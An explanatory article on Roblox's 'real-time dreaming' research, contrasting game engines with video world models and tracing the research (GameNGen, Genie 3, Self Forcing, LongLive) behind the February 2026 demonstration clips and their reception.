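# Roblox's "real-time dreaming": the AI world model shown in February 2026 and what became of it

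## Roblox, game engines and video world models

Real-time dreaming is Roblox's name for its research on generating a playable video world from text or an image and changing that world while someone plays. Roblox, an American company whose online platform hosts games made by its users, showed recorded clips of the work in February 2026 as a research demonstration, not a product. Roblox (2026) called real-time dreaming its "most ambitious research project" in a post announcing a different tool that creators could try.

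Roblox's business depends on software that keeps a record of everything in a game and draws the picture from that record. The model behind the clips produced the picture directly, and most of what later happened to the project resulted from that difference.

### The platform

People outside the company make nearly all the games on Roblox. In a 2026 talk to graphics engineers, Sergey Makeev, a senior technical director at Roblox, described it as a platform, meaning the engine, the cloud services, the content system and the community on top. Makeev said it is not a single game or an engine that other firms can license. Roblox calls the people who build on it "creators" and the games or places they build "experiences".

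Roblox supplies Roblox Studio (the free program in which creators build), the Roblox Client (the app in which people play) and Roblox Cloud (the servers and services behind both), according to *Roblox Corp*, edgar.tools' summary of the annual report that the company filed in February 2026. Players buy a virtual currency called Robux, which creators earn and can cash out. Publishing takes one click, and players never install an update. Creators release new versions of about 26 percent of the top 1,000 games on any given day, according to Makeev.

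Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* reported 144 million daily users for the fourth quarter of 2025, 69 percent more than a year before. Of the users whose age Roblox had checked by the end of January 2026, 35 percent were under 13 and another 38 percent were between 13 and 17. The number of people on the platform at once peaked at 45 million in August 2025, according to David Baszucki, the founder and chief executive (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Roblox Corporation FQ4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026). Growth has since stalled. *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* (Takahashi, 2026) reported 138 million daily users for the third quarter of 2026, up from 123 million in the previous quarter but down from 152 million a year earlier.

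### How an engine draws a crate

A game engine is software that stores the state of a game, applies its rules and physics, and draws the picture. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that imitate games, describes a loop from action to state to observation and illustrates it with the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine checks the character's stamina and whether the boss's position and movement leave it open to a hit. It then applies the combat rules and settles the outcome before drawing the result.

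Roblox stores a game's state in the data model, a structured record of every object in a place and the scripts that govern their behavior. Roblox's *Data model*, a page in its creator documentation, calls this record the "source of truth" that the engine simulates and renders.

Suppose a creator has built a yard with a wooden crate in it. The data model holds an entry for the crate, with its position, rotation, size, material, colour and mass. According to Roblox's guide for developers who come from Unreal, a rival engine, such parts have physics built in, so the creator need not switch it on. When a player walks into the crate, the engine works out the push and writes a new position into the record, changing it from 10 to 14 along one axis, for example. The server sends the change to every connected player's device, a process that Roblox's *Client-server runtime* calls replication. Each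 device then renders the scene. This last step calculates the colour of every pixel from the stored shapes and materials, the lights and the position of that player's camera, and does not change the crate.

Suppose the player then walks behind a building for ten minutes. The crate is off the screen and may not even be in the memory of the player's device, because the server can send each device just the part of the world it needs. The server still stores the crate's position as 14, so the engine draws it there when the player comes back. A second player who joined after the push also sees it at 14. However, each server runs its own copy of the published place, so on a new server the crate is back at 10 unless the creator has written a script that saves the change.

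Making the crate look real takes the engine a lot of work. Someone has to supply the grain of the wood and the dust on the lid, and the player's device has to compute how light falls on them. ByteByteGo interviewed Anupam Singh, Roblox's senior vice president of engineering, for *Inside Roblox's Bet on World Models*, which lists the usual shortcuts: engines calculate lighting in advance, swap in simpler versions of distant objects and reuse textures. Video models are good at producing this kind of realistic detail.

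### How a video world model draws the same crate

A video world model is an AI model that predicts the next video frames from earlier frames, the player's actions and a prompt. Training on large amounts of video fits it to what usually follows what. In symbols, the model estimates

p(next frame | earlier frames, action, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The expression is a probability distribution over all the frames that could come next, and the player sees one sample from it. If the prompt mentions a yard and the player walks round a corner into an area no frame has yet shown, many continuations are plausible, and the model produces one of them. In practice, the "earlier frames" are only a limited window of recent ones.

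Doing this on raw pixels would take a lot of computation. A colour frame of 832 by 480 pixels, the size Roblox gave for its model, contains about 1.2 million numbers. Video models therefore work on latents, a compressed numerical form of the video, and a decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels. If a compressor described each block of 8 by 8 pixels with 16 numbers, for example, the same frame would shrink to about 100,000 numbers.

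The usual way to produce a new latent is diffusion. Engineers add random noise to the latents of real video and train a network to estimate that noise. To generate a frame, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats until a clean latent remains. The network also receives the earlier frames, the action and the prompt at every step, and these guide which picture emerges.

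Action conditioning means feeding the player's key presses or camera moves to the model so that the next frames respond to them. Li and colleagues found that some systems attach the state of the keyboard and mouse to each frame as a list of numbers, while others translate the keys into a camera path. Still others learn a set of actions from video without recorded controls. Walking and looking around work best. Combat is harder, partly because the same key can mean different things depending on the state of the game.

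The last ingredient is autoregressive generation, in which the model produces frames in order, each based on the earlier ones. An ordinary video generator makes a whole clip in one pass, so the end of the clip can influence its beginning. This does not work for a game, because later frames depend on actions the player has not chosen yet. An autoregressive model adds each finished frame to the history, takes the player's next action, and generates the next frame from both. Mistakes also enter the history and can accumulate over a long session.

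In the yard example, the prompt asks for a wooden crate, the opening frames show one, and the player holds down the forward key. In the training video, boxes that people lean on tend to slide, so the next frames will likely show the crate sliding. This may look entirely convincing, even though no part of the system has calculated a mass or recorded a position. If the creator had filled the crate with iron, an engine would store a larger mass and the crate would stay put. The video model could reflect the iron only if the prompt or the picture revealed it. Li and colleagues make the same point with a sword stroke that either kills or wounds depending on how much health the target has left, which the image may not show.

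When the player turns away, the crate exists only in earlier frames. The network can use those frames while they remain in the window. After they drop out, the model's input no longer includes the crate's new position. When the player returns, the model generates a plausible yard, which may have the crate in its old place or a barrel instead. In the ByteByteGo interview, Singh asked, "If the character turns back, is the world still the same?" and answered that in most video models it will not be.

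Many research systems use a longer memory to address this, but it only partly solves the problem. A system that stores old views and looks them up by camera position may have two views of the yard, one from before the push and one from after, and the earlier one is now out of date. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era (2026)*, another survey, says that returning an old view "is wrong if an object has moved".

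Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, measured something close to this. They gave 23 video generators a scene and an event, such as a cat jumping onto a bed, had the camera turn away and come back, and checked whether the cat was on the bed. Across 9,600 videos, the models tended to resume the scene where the camera had left it, with the cat still on the floor, rather than lose the cat altogether. They failed more often on objects that should have changed in place than on objects that should have moved, so a crate that broke open off screen would be a harder case than one that slid. Increasing model size did not help, as the score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the Wan model to 0.62 with a 14-billion-parameter version. The test matches the crate example only loosely, since the events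 came from a prompt and nobody was playing. An automatic grader did most of the scoring, though the team calibrated it against 2,547 human verdicts.

A video model doesn't have to lose the crate. *WorldCraft* (2026) describes a research model that suppresses memories that conflict with an object's updated position. It recovered a moved object in its new place after up to four consecutive blocks of video in which the object was out of sight, though that is a short time compared with ten minutes behind a building. Most video world models keep no separate record of the world, and whatever memory they have serves to make the next picture look right. *Programmable World Model* (2026) describes a system in which a small engine keeps that record and the video model draws the picture. Roblox Reality, which Roblox announced in April 2026, divides the work in the same way.

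### Three things people call an AI-generated world

News reports use "AI-generated world" for products that have little in common except that users start by typing a prompt. The crate example helps distinguish them.

One product is video that responds to input. The user gets a stream of frames rather than separate objects, so they can't select a crate, resize it or copy it into another game.

Another is 3D geometry. World Labs (2026), an American start-up, describes its product Marble as making persistent 3D worlds from images, video or text. The crate in such a world has a shape and a location, so it stays where it is when the camera turns, but it will not slide until somebody imports the geometry into an engine and adds physics. World Labs also built RTFM, which is called a world model too but outputs frames instead of a 3D scene. The company presents RTFM as a renderer learned from data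 that draws its frames in real time on a single H100 chip.

The remaining type of product generates code or objects and places them in an engine. Roblox's 4D generation, which entered public testing in the same week as the clips, is an example. When a player types a request for a car, the tool adds a body, four separate wheels and the scripts that make them turn. A generated object, such as a crate, is stored in the data model like any other object. The server tracks it, every player sees it in the same spot, and its creator can change it afterwards.

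Real-time dreaming, as Roblox showed it in February 2026, is responsive video, though the company did not always make this clear. In its shareholder letter, it promised "fully interactive lifelike worlds", which could describe any of the three. Its post on X, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Roblox brags about its experimental AI tech*, was more exact, using the phrase "fully playable video worlds" and describing the model as action conditioned. On the February call, Baszucki also warned investors to distinguish work in "video latent space" from the synchronised, multiplayer 3D worlds that Roblox builds.

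Roblox uses the name "real-time dreaming" for both the model and a much larger goal, which causes some of the confusion. GamesBeat's *Roblox launches 4D Creation into open beta*, which draws on the company's press material, calls real-time dreaming Roblox's "North Star" and says it would need to combine the visual quality of a world model with the consistency of a game, in real time and with objects that persist.

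## 2024 and 2025: how video models became fast enough to play

Roblox has not published a paper or code for the model in its February 2026 clips. Outsiders' knowledge of how to build such a model comes from research groups and start-ups that described their own systems in 2024 and 2025, and Roblox may have done some things differently. Those groups faced two problems. A good video generator took more than a minute to make five seconds of footage, and the faster kind, which worked frame by frame, produced worse pictures the longer it ran.

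### DOOM, Minecraft and Genie 3

In August 2024 a team at Google showed a neural network running the 1993 shooter *DOOM*. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) described the system, GameNGen, which generated 20 frames per second on one TPU, Google's own AI chip. The team started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that makes still images from text, and replaced its text input with key presses. For training footage, they recorded another AI program as it learned to play *DOOM*. GameNGen generated each new frame from the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play.

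Ten people compared short clips of GameNGen with clips of the real game and picked out the real one 58 to 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they did no better than chance. But these comparisons only tested how the game looked, because three seconds of video can't show whether a monster killed two minutes earlier is still dead. The researchers, who knew GameNGen's weak points, could often tell the two apart after a few seconds.

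GameNGen kept no list of dead monsters, but some of the game's state was visible because *DOOM* displays the player's health and ammunition on the screen. Valevski and colleagues think the network learned to infer much of the rest from such clues. If ammunition is low, for example, the player has probably cleared the area already. These inferences can fail. The program that supplied the footage usually fired when enemies were present, so a player who keeps shooting at nothing may cause an enemy to appear. Giving the network more earlier frames helped only slightly, as a standard score for how closely a predicted frame matches the real one rose from 20.94 with one earlier frame to 22.03 with two, and then only to 22.36 with 64.

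Two months later the AI start-up Decart and the chip start-up Etched released *Oasis* (2024), a playable imitation of *Minecraft*. It also ran at 20 frames per second, and a player could break blocks, pick up items and open chests, all without a physics engine. The picture was only 360 lines high on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, according to TechSpot. The model also had a short memory. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground found a brand new world on looking back.

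GameNGen and Oasis each imitated one existing game, so players could not request a different world. Google DeepMind built its Genie models to allow this. Genie 2, from December 2024, turned an image into a world that players could explore, but only for about 10 to 20 seconds and at a resolution of up to 360p, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

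Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the strongest such model publicly described that year. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, reported that it generated worlds from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames per second, and that these worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. The model's visual memory reached back about one minute, so trees beside a building looked the same when the player turned back to them. Players could also type "promptable world events", such as a change in the weather or a new character, while the world was running.

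Google listed limits that matter for a company like Roblox. The player's own character could do only a narrow range of things, and typed events changed the world without the character doing anything. Simulating several independent characters interacting in one world was still a research problem. Sessions lasted only minutes. Google first gave access to a small group of academics and creators, and a wider release, Project Genie, came only in 2026.

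### Why nobody can play an ordinary video generator

Most video generators are diffusion models built as transformers, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. The program cuts the compressed video into small patches, or tokens, and the network repeatedly lets each token collect information from other tokens. This operation is attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

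output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, so it contributes more. This lets a patch of crate in one frame take its colour from the same crate in another.

In an ordinary generator this works in both directions in time, so every frame draws on all the others at every round of noise removal. The frames all start as noise and become clear together. The first isn't finished until the last is, so a player has no chance to intervene between them.

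The wait is also long. The Chinese company Alibaba's open video model family, Wan 2.1, includes a small version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) timed this version on a single H100 in *Self Forcing*. It took 103 seconds to produce a five-second clip, and the viewer sees nothing until the end because all the frames finish at once.

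The remedy for the first difficulty is to let each frame attend to earlier frames but not later ones. This also saves computation. Later frames cannot alter a finished frame, so its keys and values stay fixed and the program can store them in a key-value cache. To make the next frame, the network computes queries, keys and values only for the new tokens and looks up the stored keys and values for earlier ones. A generator with two-way attention has to recompute everything, because each new frame would change the old ones. According to *LongLive* (2025), a paper by researchers at Nvidia, MIT and other institutions, one such model, SkyReels-V2, needed about 50 minutes on an H100 to make a minute of video.

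### Drift

Backward-looking attention makes play possible. During training, the earlier frames usually come from real video. For example, the network receives the true frames 1 to 9 and a noisy version of the true frame 10, and is trained to remove the noise. This method, called teacher forcing, is stable, and it lets a computer train on every frame of a clip in parallel because all the true frames are available from the start.

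During play, the network has no true frames to continue from, so it uses frames it generated, which contain small errors that real video never has. Suppose the crate in frame 10 comes out slightly too orange. The earlier frames were always right in training, so the network learned to rely on them. It makes frame 11 match the orange crate and adds a small error of its own. Frame 12 then starts from both errors. This gap between training and use is called exposure bias, and the gradual decay it causes is called drift.

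When Valevski and colleagues ran GameNGen with the player standing still, the image fell apart after 20 to 30 frames, little more than a second, even though nothing in the scene should have changed. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier frames during training and giving the network the noise level, which taught it to correct errors in those frames instead of copying them. With this change, the same scene remained stable.

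Oasis used a related technique, diffusion forcing, which gives every frame in a training clip its own random amount of noise. Decart and Etched also added noise during play, at the start of each frame's clean-up, and removed it towards the end so that the model could use fine detail from earlier frames.

However, random noise is a poor substitute for a network's real mistakes. Noise covers a crate in speckles, whereas a network might turn it more orange with every frame. *Causal-rCM* (2026), a later comparison of the training methods, says the gap remains under diffusion forcing for this reason. Huang and colleagues argue that adding noise during play also makes successive frames less consistent, complicates the cache and adds delay.

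### Self Forcing

In June 2025 Xun Huang, then at Adobe Research, and four co-authors proposed Self Forcing, a more direct solution that trains the network on its own output. Huang later founded Morpheus AI, which Roblox bought in 2026. Roblox describes Self Forcing as a foundation of Morpheus AI's technology.

The method begins with a rule of probability that every frame-by-frame model uses. The probability of a whole video is the product of the probabilities of its frames, each given the frames before it. For three frames,

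p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Teacher forcing trains the network to predict each frame separately, given the real frames before it. In Self Forcing, the network generates those earlier frames itself, as it will during play.

In each round of training, the program gives the network a text prompt and an empty cache. The network turns noise into the first frame, and the program stores that frame's keys and values in the cache. The network makes the second frame from fresh noise and the cache, the program stores that one too, and the process repeats to the end of a five-second clip. The program judges the result and adjusts the network only after the clip is finished. Any errors in frame 1 are in the cache when the network makes frame 2, so it has to learn to cope with them.

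Doing this with an ordinary diffusion model would take far too much computation, since such a model may need 50 or more rounds of noise removal per frame and training would have to trace the effect of every round. Huang and colleagues cut the number to four. In each round the network estimates the clean frame directly, and the program then mixes in a smaller amount of new noise before the next round. They saved more memory by tracing the calculation back through only one round per frame during training. The program picks that round at random, so all four get trained over many clips. Training also does not trace a frame's errors back into earlier stored frames.

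Under teacher forcing, each predicted frame can be checked against the real next frame, but a video the network has invented has no real next frame to check against. Self Forcing therefore scores whole clips and tries to bring the distribution of the network's clips, p_model(x₁, …, x_N), close to that of real clips, p_data(x₁, …, x_N), where N is the number of frames.

The team tried three ways of measuring that closeness and reported its main results with one named distribution matching distillation. It uses two further networks. Each takes a noisy clip and estimates its score, meaning the direction in which a small change would make the clip more probable. The first network gives the direction for realistic video. The second keeps learning from the generator's own clips and gives the direction for those. Training pushes the generator along the difference:

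correction = score for realistic video − score for the generator's video

If the generator's clips tend to become garish towards the end, the second network will rate garish endings as normal but the first will not. The difference between their ratings will point towards calmer colours. Comparing single frames with real ones could miss this fault, because it develops over the course of the clip.

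"Realistic video" here means video like that produced by the first network, a video model called Wan 2.1, in its 14-billion-parameter version. This version of the method therefore needs text prompts but no filmed footage. The small generator learns to imitate the large one, including its mistakes about the world, so if Wan moved a heavy crate incorrectly, that movement would count as realistic.

The last component handles long videos. A cache that stored every frame would grow until the chip ran out of memory, so Self Forcing stores a fixed number of recent frames and deletes the oldest when a new one arrives. The simple version of this caused severe flicker. Wan packs four video frames into each latent frame except the first, which holds a single image. The network had always had that first frame available during training and did badly once it dropped out of the cache. Huang and colleagues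 fixed this by hiding the opening frames from the network when it generated the end of each training clip. The model then made ten-second videos at 16.1 frames per second, compared with 4.6 for the older practice of recomputing the cache each time the window moved.

The rolling cache covers a limited window, so a crate's position eventually drops out of the model's input. Self Forcing trains a network to keep its pictures clean as the window moves on, but it does not preserve what has left the window.

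### Speed, delay and picture quality

Huang and colleagues built two versions from the small Wan model. One works in chunks of three latent frames, about 12 frames of video, and the other makes one latent frame at a time. They compared both with other open models, including CausVid, an earlier fast model built on the same Wan version, and MAGI-1, which also works in chunks. All ran on a single H100. The delay is the time until the first frame appears, and the quality score is the total from VBench, which automatically tests how good a video looks and how well it fits the prompt.

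| Model | Frames per second | Delay in seconds | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (1.3B), two-way attention | 0.78 | 103 | 84.26 |
| SkyReels-V2 (1.3B) | 0.49 | 112 | 82.67 |
| MAGI-1 (4.5B) | 0.19 | 282 | 79.18 |
| CausVid (1.3B) | 17.0 | 0.69 | 81.20 |
| Self Forcing, in chunks (1.3B) | 17.0 | 0.69 | 84.31 |
| Self Forcing, one latent frame at a time (1.3B) | 8.9 | 0.45 | 84.26 |

The chunked version showed a picture about 150 times faster than the Wan model it came from and scored almost the same. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred its videos to those from Wan and the other models in the study.

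Roblox credits Self Forcing with turning slow video models into fast ones, but CausVid was exactly as fast in the table, so it seems to deserve some of the credit. CausVid already had the cache and the small number of denoising rounds that produce the speed. Self Forcing stopped the picture from decaying at that speed. CausVid's colours became more saturated as a clip went on, which Huang and colleagues traced to CausVid's training on noisy real frames.

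A second comparison supports them. Generating one latent frame at a time is a harder test than generating chunks, because it takes more steps and each step can add an error. When the team switched from chunks to single latent frames, the total score fell from 82.95 to 77.24 for a model trained with diffusion forcing, from 83.58 to 80.34 for one trained with teacher forcing, and from 84.31 to only 84.26 for one trained with Self Forcing. The team trained these models itself under similar conditions, so differences in data or size are unlikely to explain the gap.

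The method also takes little compute for a group that already has a good video model. The main training run took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s. Huang and colleagues published their code and the trained model, which they say can stream video in real time on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Any company could have built on this work in the second half of 2025 without hiring the researchers.

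The result was not yet playable as a game. It took a text prompt but no key presses, so it still needed action conditioning. The delay was also a problem. Wan's video plays at 16 frames per second, and the chunked version keeps up with that, but a player who pressed a key just after a chunk had started would wait most of a second for the next one. The other version reacts sooner but makes only 8.9 frames per second, so the video would stutter. Huang and colleagues describe the delay as low enough for uses such as live video streaming. Anupam Singh, the Roblox engineering chief, later told ByteByteGo that a game needs a delay closer to 30 milliseconds.

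The other weakness was length. The training clips lasted five seconds, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that quality still declined in much longer videos. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reported that errors built up severely beyond the trained length. The memory-saving shortcut may be partly responsible. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) points out that Self Forcing trains the network to read its cache but never to write it well, because corrections from later frames don't reach the stored keys and values of earlier ones. The mismatch between training and play probably doesn't fully explain the decline either, since *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites cases of colour shift and blurring in models that no longer have that mismatch.

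### Changing the prompt during play

Real-time dreaming also involves changing the world while someone plays. Suppose the player in the yard types "heavy snow starts to fall". A frame-by-frame model lets the program swap in the new prompt before the next frame, but the snow may still come late or not at all.

*LongLive* explains that this happens because the prompt leaves traces in the cache. A video transformer alternates between two kinds of attention. In cross-attention the video tokens collect information from the words of the prompt, and in self-attention they collect it from one another and from the cached frames. The keys and values that the program stores for each frame therefore reflect the prompt as well as the picture. If the prompt changes after a few seconds of "a sunny yard with a wooden crate", the new prompt enters through cross-attention, but the cached frames still pull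 each new frame towards the old description.

Emptying the cache removes the old prompt and the stored information about the yard. The snow appears, but the crate, the fence and the light may all change at once.

LongLive solves this by recomputing the cache when the prompt changes. The program runs the recent frames it has already generated through the network again with the new prompt and stores the new keys and values. The cache then contains the same yard, described as snowy. To save time, the program does this only for the frames in the current window. The team also put a prompt change into each long training sequence to train the network to continue from a recomputed cache.

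They tested the three options on ten-second videos in which the prompt changed after five seconds. One automatic score measured whether the main subject stayed the same, and another, CLIP, measured how well the pictures fitted the text. Emptying the cache gave 89.59 for the subject and 28.95 for the text. Keeping the old cache gave 93.69 and 25.92, so the scene was more continuous but followed the new prompt less well. Recomputing gave 94.04 and 27.87, which was the best continuity of the three and recovered about two thirds of the lost fit to the prompt. It took roughly 6 percent more time on a video of that length.

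LongLive also made longer sessions possible. It started from the same small Wan model and a version of Self Forcing, then continued training on sequences of up to a minute. The large model evaluated these five seconds at a time because it too had been trained only on short clips. LongLive kept the opening frames permanently in the cache as a fixed reference, alongside a short window of recent frames. It ran at 20.7 frames per second on one H100 and could generate videos up to four minutes long.

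In a harder test, the team made 160 one-minute videos, each with six prompts in a row. LongLive's score for matching the prompts fell from 28.85 in the first ten seconds to 24.32 in the last ten, while the original Self Forcing model's score fell from 28.46 to 23.19. LongLive's advantage was modest, and both models followed the later prompts less closely than the first. No player controlled the video in this test either.

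By September 2025, researchers had published a method for generating video that streams in real time and changes when someone types, but the typing changed only the picture, not any stored record of the world.

### What Dynamics Lab and Lucid had built

Two start-ups had meanwhile put similar ideas into things people could try, and the founders of both joined Roblox in late 2025.

Dynamics Lab, founded by Joe Chen, launched Mirage on 5 July 2025, a month before Genie 3, according to Product Hunt's *Mirage* (2025). Players could change its worlds as they played, using typed text, a keyboard or a controller. *Research Preview*, the launch text, presents two playable demonstrations, Urban Chaos and Coastal Drift, and calls Mirage an engine for user-generated content ("UGC"), which is also the basis of Roblox's business.

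Its successor, Mirage 2, let users upload a picture, such as a photo or a child's crayon drawing, and walk around in it. They could type changes to the world as they played, save it and send friends a link. According to The Decoder's *Mirage 2 allows users to turn sketches and photos into interactive game worlds*, it was a clear technical advance on the first version, but its controls were imprecise and its picture unstable, and Genie 3 was far ahead on both. However, anyone could try Mirage 2 online, while Genie 3 was not yet open to the public and probably needed much more computing power.

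Mirage 2 comes closest of the 2025 systems to what Roblox would call real-time dreaming, since it started from an image, responded to the controls and accepted typed changes. In its account of the hires, Roblox describes Chen's earlier product in detail but doesn't say whether any of that product's code or training went into the February model.

At Lucid, Alberto Hojel and a co-founder trained a model to imitate *Minecraft* from 200 hours of gameplay, and Lucid reported more than 20 frames per second on an RTX 4090. Much of the speed came from an encoder that shrank each frame 128-fold in space, which left far fewer tokens for the network to process. Compression can also damage detail. GameNGen's team had to retrain part of their model because a milder form of compression garbled the numbers in *DOOM*'s status bar. Lucid also called its model five times faster than Oasis, which it put at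 under 4 frames per second. Decart and Etched had reported 20 for Oasis on data-centre chips, so Lucid's figure presumably refers to a gaming card. The comparison is fair for someone playing at home, but it doesn't mean that Oasis was slow on its makers' hardware.

Roblox writes that Hojel founded Lucid on the principle that generated worlds need "deterministic game logic", meaning rules that give the same result every time. At launch, Lucid promised nearly the opposite, a model that would learn the rules from pixels and replace traditional engines and their hard-coded physics. It advertised "the last game engine humanity ever needs". Hojel may well have changed position after seeing what such a model fails to retain. At Roblox, Hojel worked on connecting video models to the game engine, and joined chief executive David Baszucki on the company's podcast, Roblox Tech Talks, to discuss real-time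 video world models that build on Roblox's 3D simulation.

### A familiar video format

Roblox said its February model produced video at 832 by 480 pixels and 16 frames per second. The small Wan 2.1 model that Self Forcing and LongLive started from has the same resolution and frame rate. The large version of Wan 2.1 also uses them by default, according to *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026), which compared many video models.

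Wan would have been a practical choice. Alibaba's Wan Team released the code and all the models for anyone to use with *Wan* (2025), and by the autumn of 2025 other groups had published the steps for making the small model stream video and respond to new prompts. A company that followed those steps would get video of exactly this size and speed unless it chose to change either.

The match doesn't prove that Roblox built its model on Wan. Developers can set a video model's output to many sizes, and LTX-Video, an unrelated open model from Lightricks, also ran at 832 by 480 and 16 frames per second in the same study. Roblox could also have trained its own model in that format to make comparisons easier, since researchers already used it widely.

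## February 2026: what Roblox showed

Roblox announced real-time dreaming on about 4 and 5 February 2026 as an addition to the launch of 4D generation, its tool that turns text into working objects such as cars. Most of the company's material covered 4D generation. Outsiders learned about the dreaming model mainly from a press briefing, a few lines in a newsroom post, a short video featuring chief executive David Baszucki, and a post on X.

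### The order of events

Baszucki's video probably predates the February launch by about three weeks. NWPS's *Our CEO David Baszucki shares how new AI world models could help* (2026), a repost of a Roblox video, dates from 12 January. MMOHuts' *Roblox tests a text-to-3D beta* included a video with the same title in its coverage of the launch. The title is the only evidence that the two videos are the same, but the earlier date fits Roblox's launch-day statement that Baszucki had "recently" shown an early demonstration on Roblox Today.

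At the end of January, Google opened Project Genie, the public version of Genie 3, to subscribers in the United States. Less than a week later, on 4 February, Roblox moved 4D generation into open beta. Kachwala (2026) reported the launch for Reuters that day in *Roblox launches AI tech that generates functioning models with natural language*. The Star in Malaysia dated the same story 5 February because of the time difference.

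The Verge also published its report on the 4th. Anupam Singh, Roblox's engineering chief, had briefed its reporter by video call (Peters, 2026, *Roblox calls its take on AI world models ‘real-time dreaming’*).

The post on X is harder to date. Kotaku's *Roblox Advertises AI Tools That Immediately Rip Off Clair Obscur* says Roblox added it on 5 February as a reply to its own announcement of 4D generation. GamesRadar+ reproduced the post with the same date, but neither outlet gives a time. X shows dates in the reader's time zone, and London is eight hours ahead of California, so a post made at Roblox's headquarters in the late afternoon of 4 February would appear in London as 5 February. This report uses 5 February, though the post may have gone up on the 4th in California.

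Also on 5 February, the technology podcast No Priors released a long interview with Baszucki, *Introducing 4D Creation Open Beta* (2026). It contains the fullest explanation of what he thought dreaming was for.

### A tsunami and a boat

The recording Singh played for Peters showed a Viking-themed world. One prompt added a tsunami, and the next added a boat for the Viking to board. Peters thought Baszucki's video showed the same demonstration.

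Roblox did not name the person who typed the prompts and steered the Viking, but it was presumably an employee, since the model ran only inside the company. The Viking stayed in the scene through both changes, so the model continued the existing video instead of starting a new one for each prompt. The published descriptions don't cover what happened to the village when the water arrived, or whether the player ever turned away and came back.

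The boat is the more interesting of the two additions because boarding it involves both the character and the new object. A wave can roll through the background without the character doing anything, which was also how typed events worked in Genie 3. In press material reported by GamesBeat, Roblox listed this kind of interaction among the requirements for dreaming: "simple player inputs must drive contextual actions". For example, the same forward input should move the Viking ahead on grass but make the Viking climb in at the edge of a boat.

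A game engine needs a rule for boarding a boat, such as a script that detects the player nearby and attaches the character to a seat. A video model must instead learn from its training footage that people who walk up to boats often get into them. Peters's account does not establish whether the Viking boarded because the player pressed a key or because the prompt described a Viking climbing aboard. The first would be evidence that the model had learned some of this, while the second would show only that it followed a description.

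Peters noted that Project Genie, Google's public product, could not change its worlds in the way the Viking clip showed. Google had demonstrated the same ability in Genie 3 six months before the clip but left it out of Project Genie, saying that promptable events were "not yet included in this prototype" (GamingOnLinux, 2026).

Viewers of Baszucki's version were not impressed by how it looked. MMOHuts called it a "rough, low-framerate environment". PCGamesN's *Roblox brings 4D creation tools to its open-source AI model* (2026) made fun of the Viking for walking like a lizard trying out a human body. The walk was probably a fault in what the model had learned about people, because a low frame rate makes movement jerky but doesn't make a body move in the wrong way.

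### The glowing cave

The video on X began with the prompt "woman in a glowing cave". The model produced a woman running through a blue, underwater-looking cavern, which many viewers recognised as a blurry imitation of the 2025 game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Goswami, in *Roblox's AI Sparks Controversy After Demo Resembles Expedition 33*, wrote that "a user" typed the prompt. The user must have been someone at Roblox, because the public had no access to the model.

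The rest of the video attracted less attention. eTeknix's *Roblox Launches Generative AI, Faces Plagiarism Claims Over Clair Obscur* mentions several worlds. The only detailed description comes from a weak source, Khajiit Nation's *Roblox AI*, a repost that ends with an advertisement for game keys. According to this account, two more prompts added a flaming sword and a dragon to the woman's scene, and neither fitted convincingly into the picture. Two more worlds followed, one with an Aztec theme and a flying dinosaur.

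If that description is right, the cave clip followed the same structure as the Viking clip: a starting prompt, a character someone controlled and then typed additions. It also showed the trade-off that the 2025 paper LongLive measured between keeping the existing scene and following the new prompt. A dragon that appears on request but looks pasted in is a compromise between the two. The clip doesn't show how Roblox's model handled a change of prompt, because several methods could produce the same result.

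Some of the blur came from the size of the picture. X also compresses uploaded videos, so the original may have been a little sharper than the version viewers criticised.

### What 16 frames per second means

Roblox gave one set of technical figures in its post on X, which described a "real-time, action conditioned world model" that was "currently running internally at 16fps at 832x480p". "Action conditioned" means that the model responded to the player's controls as well as to text, and "internally" means that it ran on equipment available to Roblox rather than on players' phones or computers.

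At 16 frames per second, the time available for each frame is

1,000 ms ÷ 16 = 62.5 ms

A game running at 60 frames per second shows a new frame every 16.7 milliseconds, so a player of the Roblox model would see each frame for almost four times as long. Films use 24 frames per second, but the camera blurs fast movement within each frame, which makes the motion look smoother, and viewers don't have to aim or jump.

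The number of pixels is also modest:

832 × 480 = 399,360 pixels per frame

399,360 × 16 = 6,389,760 pixels per second

That is about 6.4 million pixels a second. On a full HD screen, which has 2,073,600 pixels, each pixel from the model would cover about five screen pixels. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had reported 720p at 24 frames per second for Genie 3. If its frames measured 1,280 by 720, it produced about 22.1 million pixels a second, roughly three and a half times as many as Roblox's model. Roblox was behind the best system Google had shown the previous August, at least in resolution and frame rate. Stealthy Gaming reported that Roblox planned to improve the model's performance, but gave no target.

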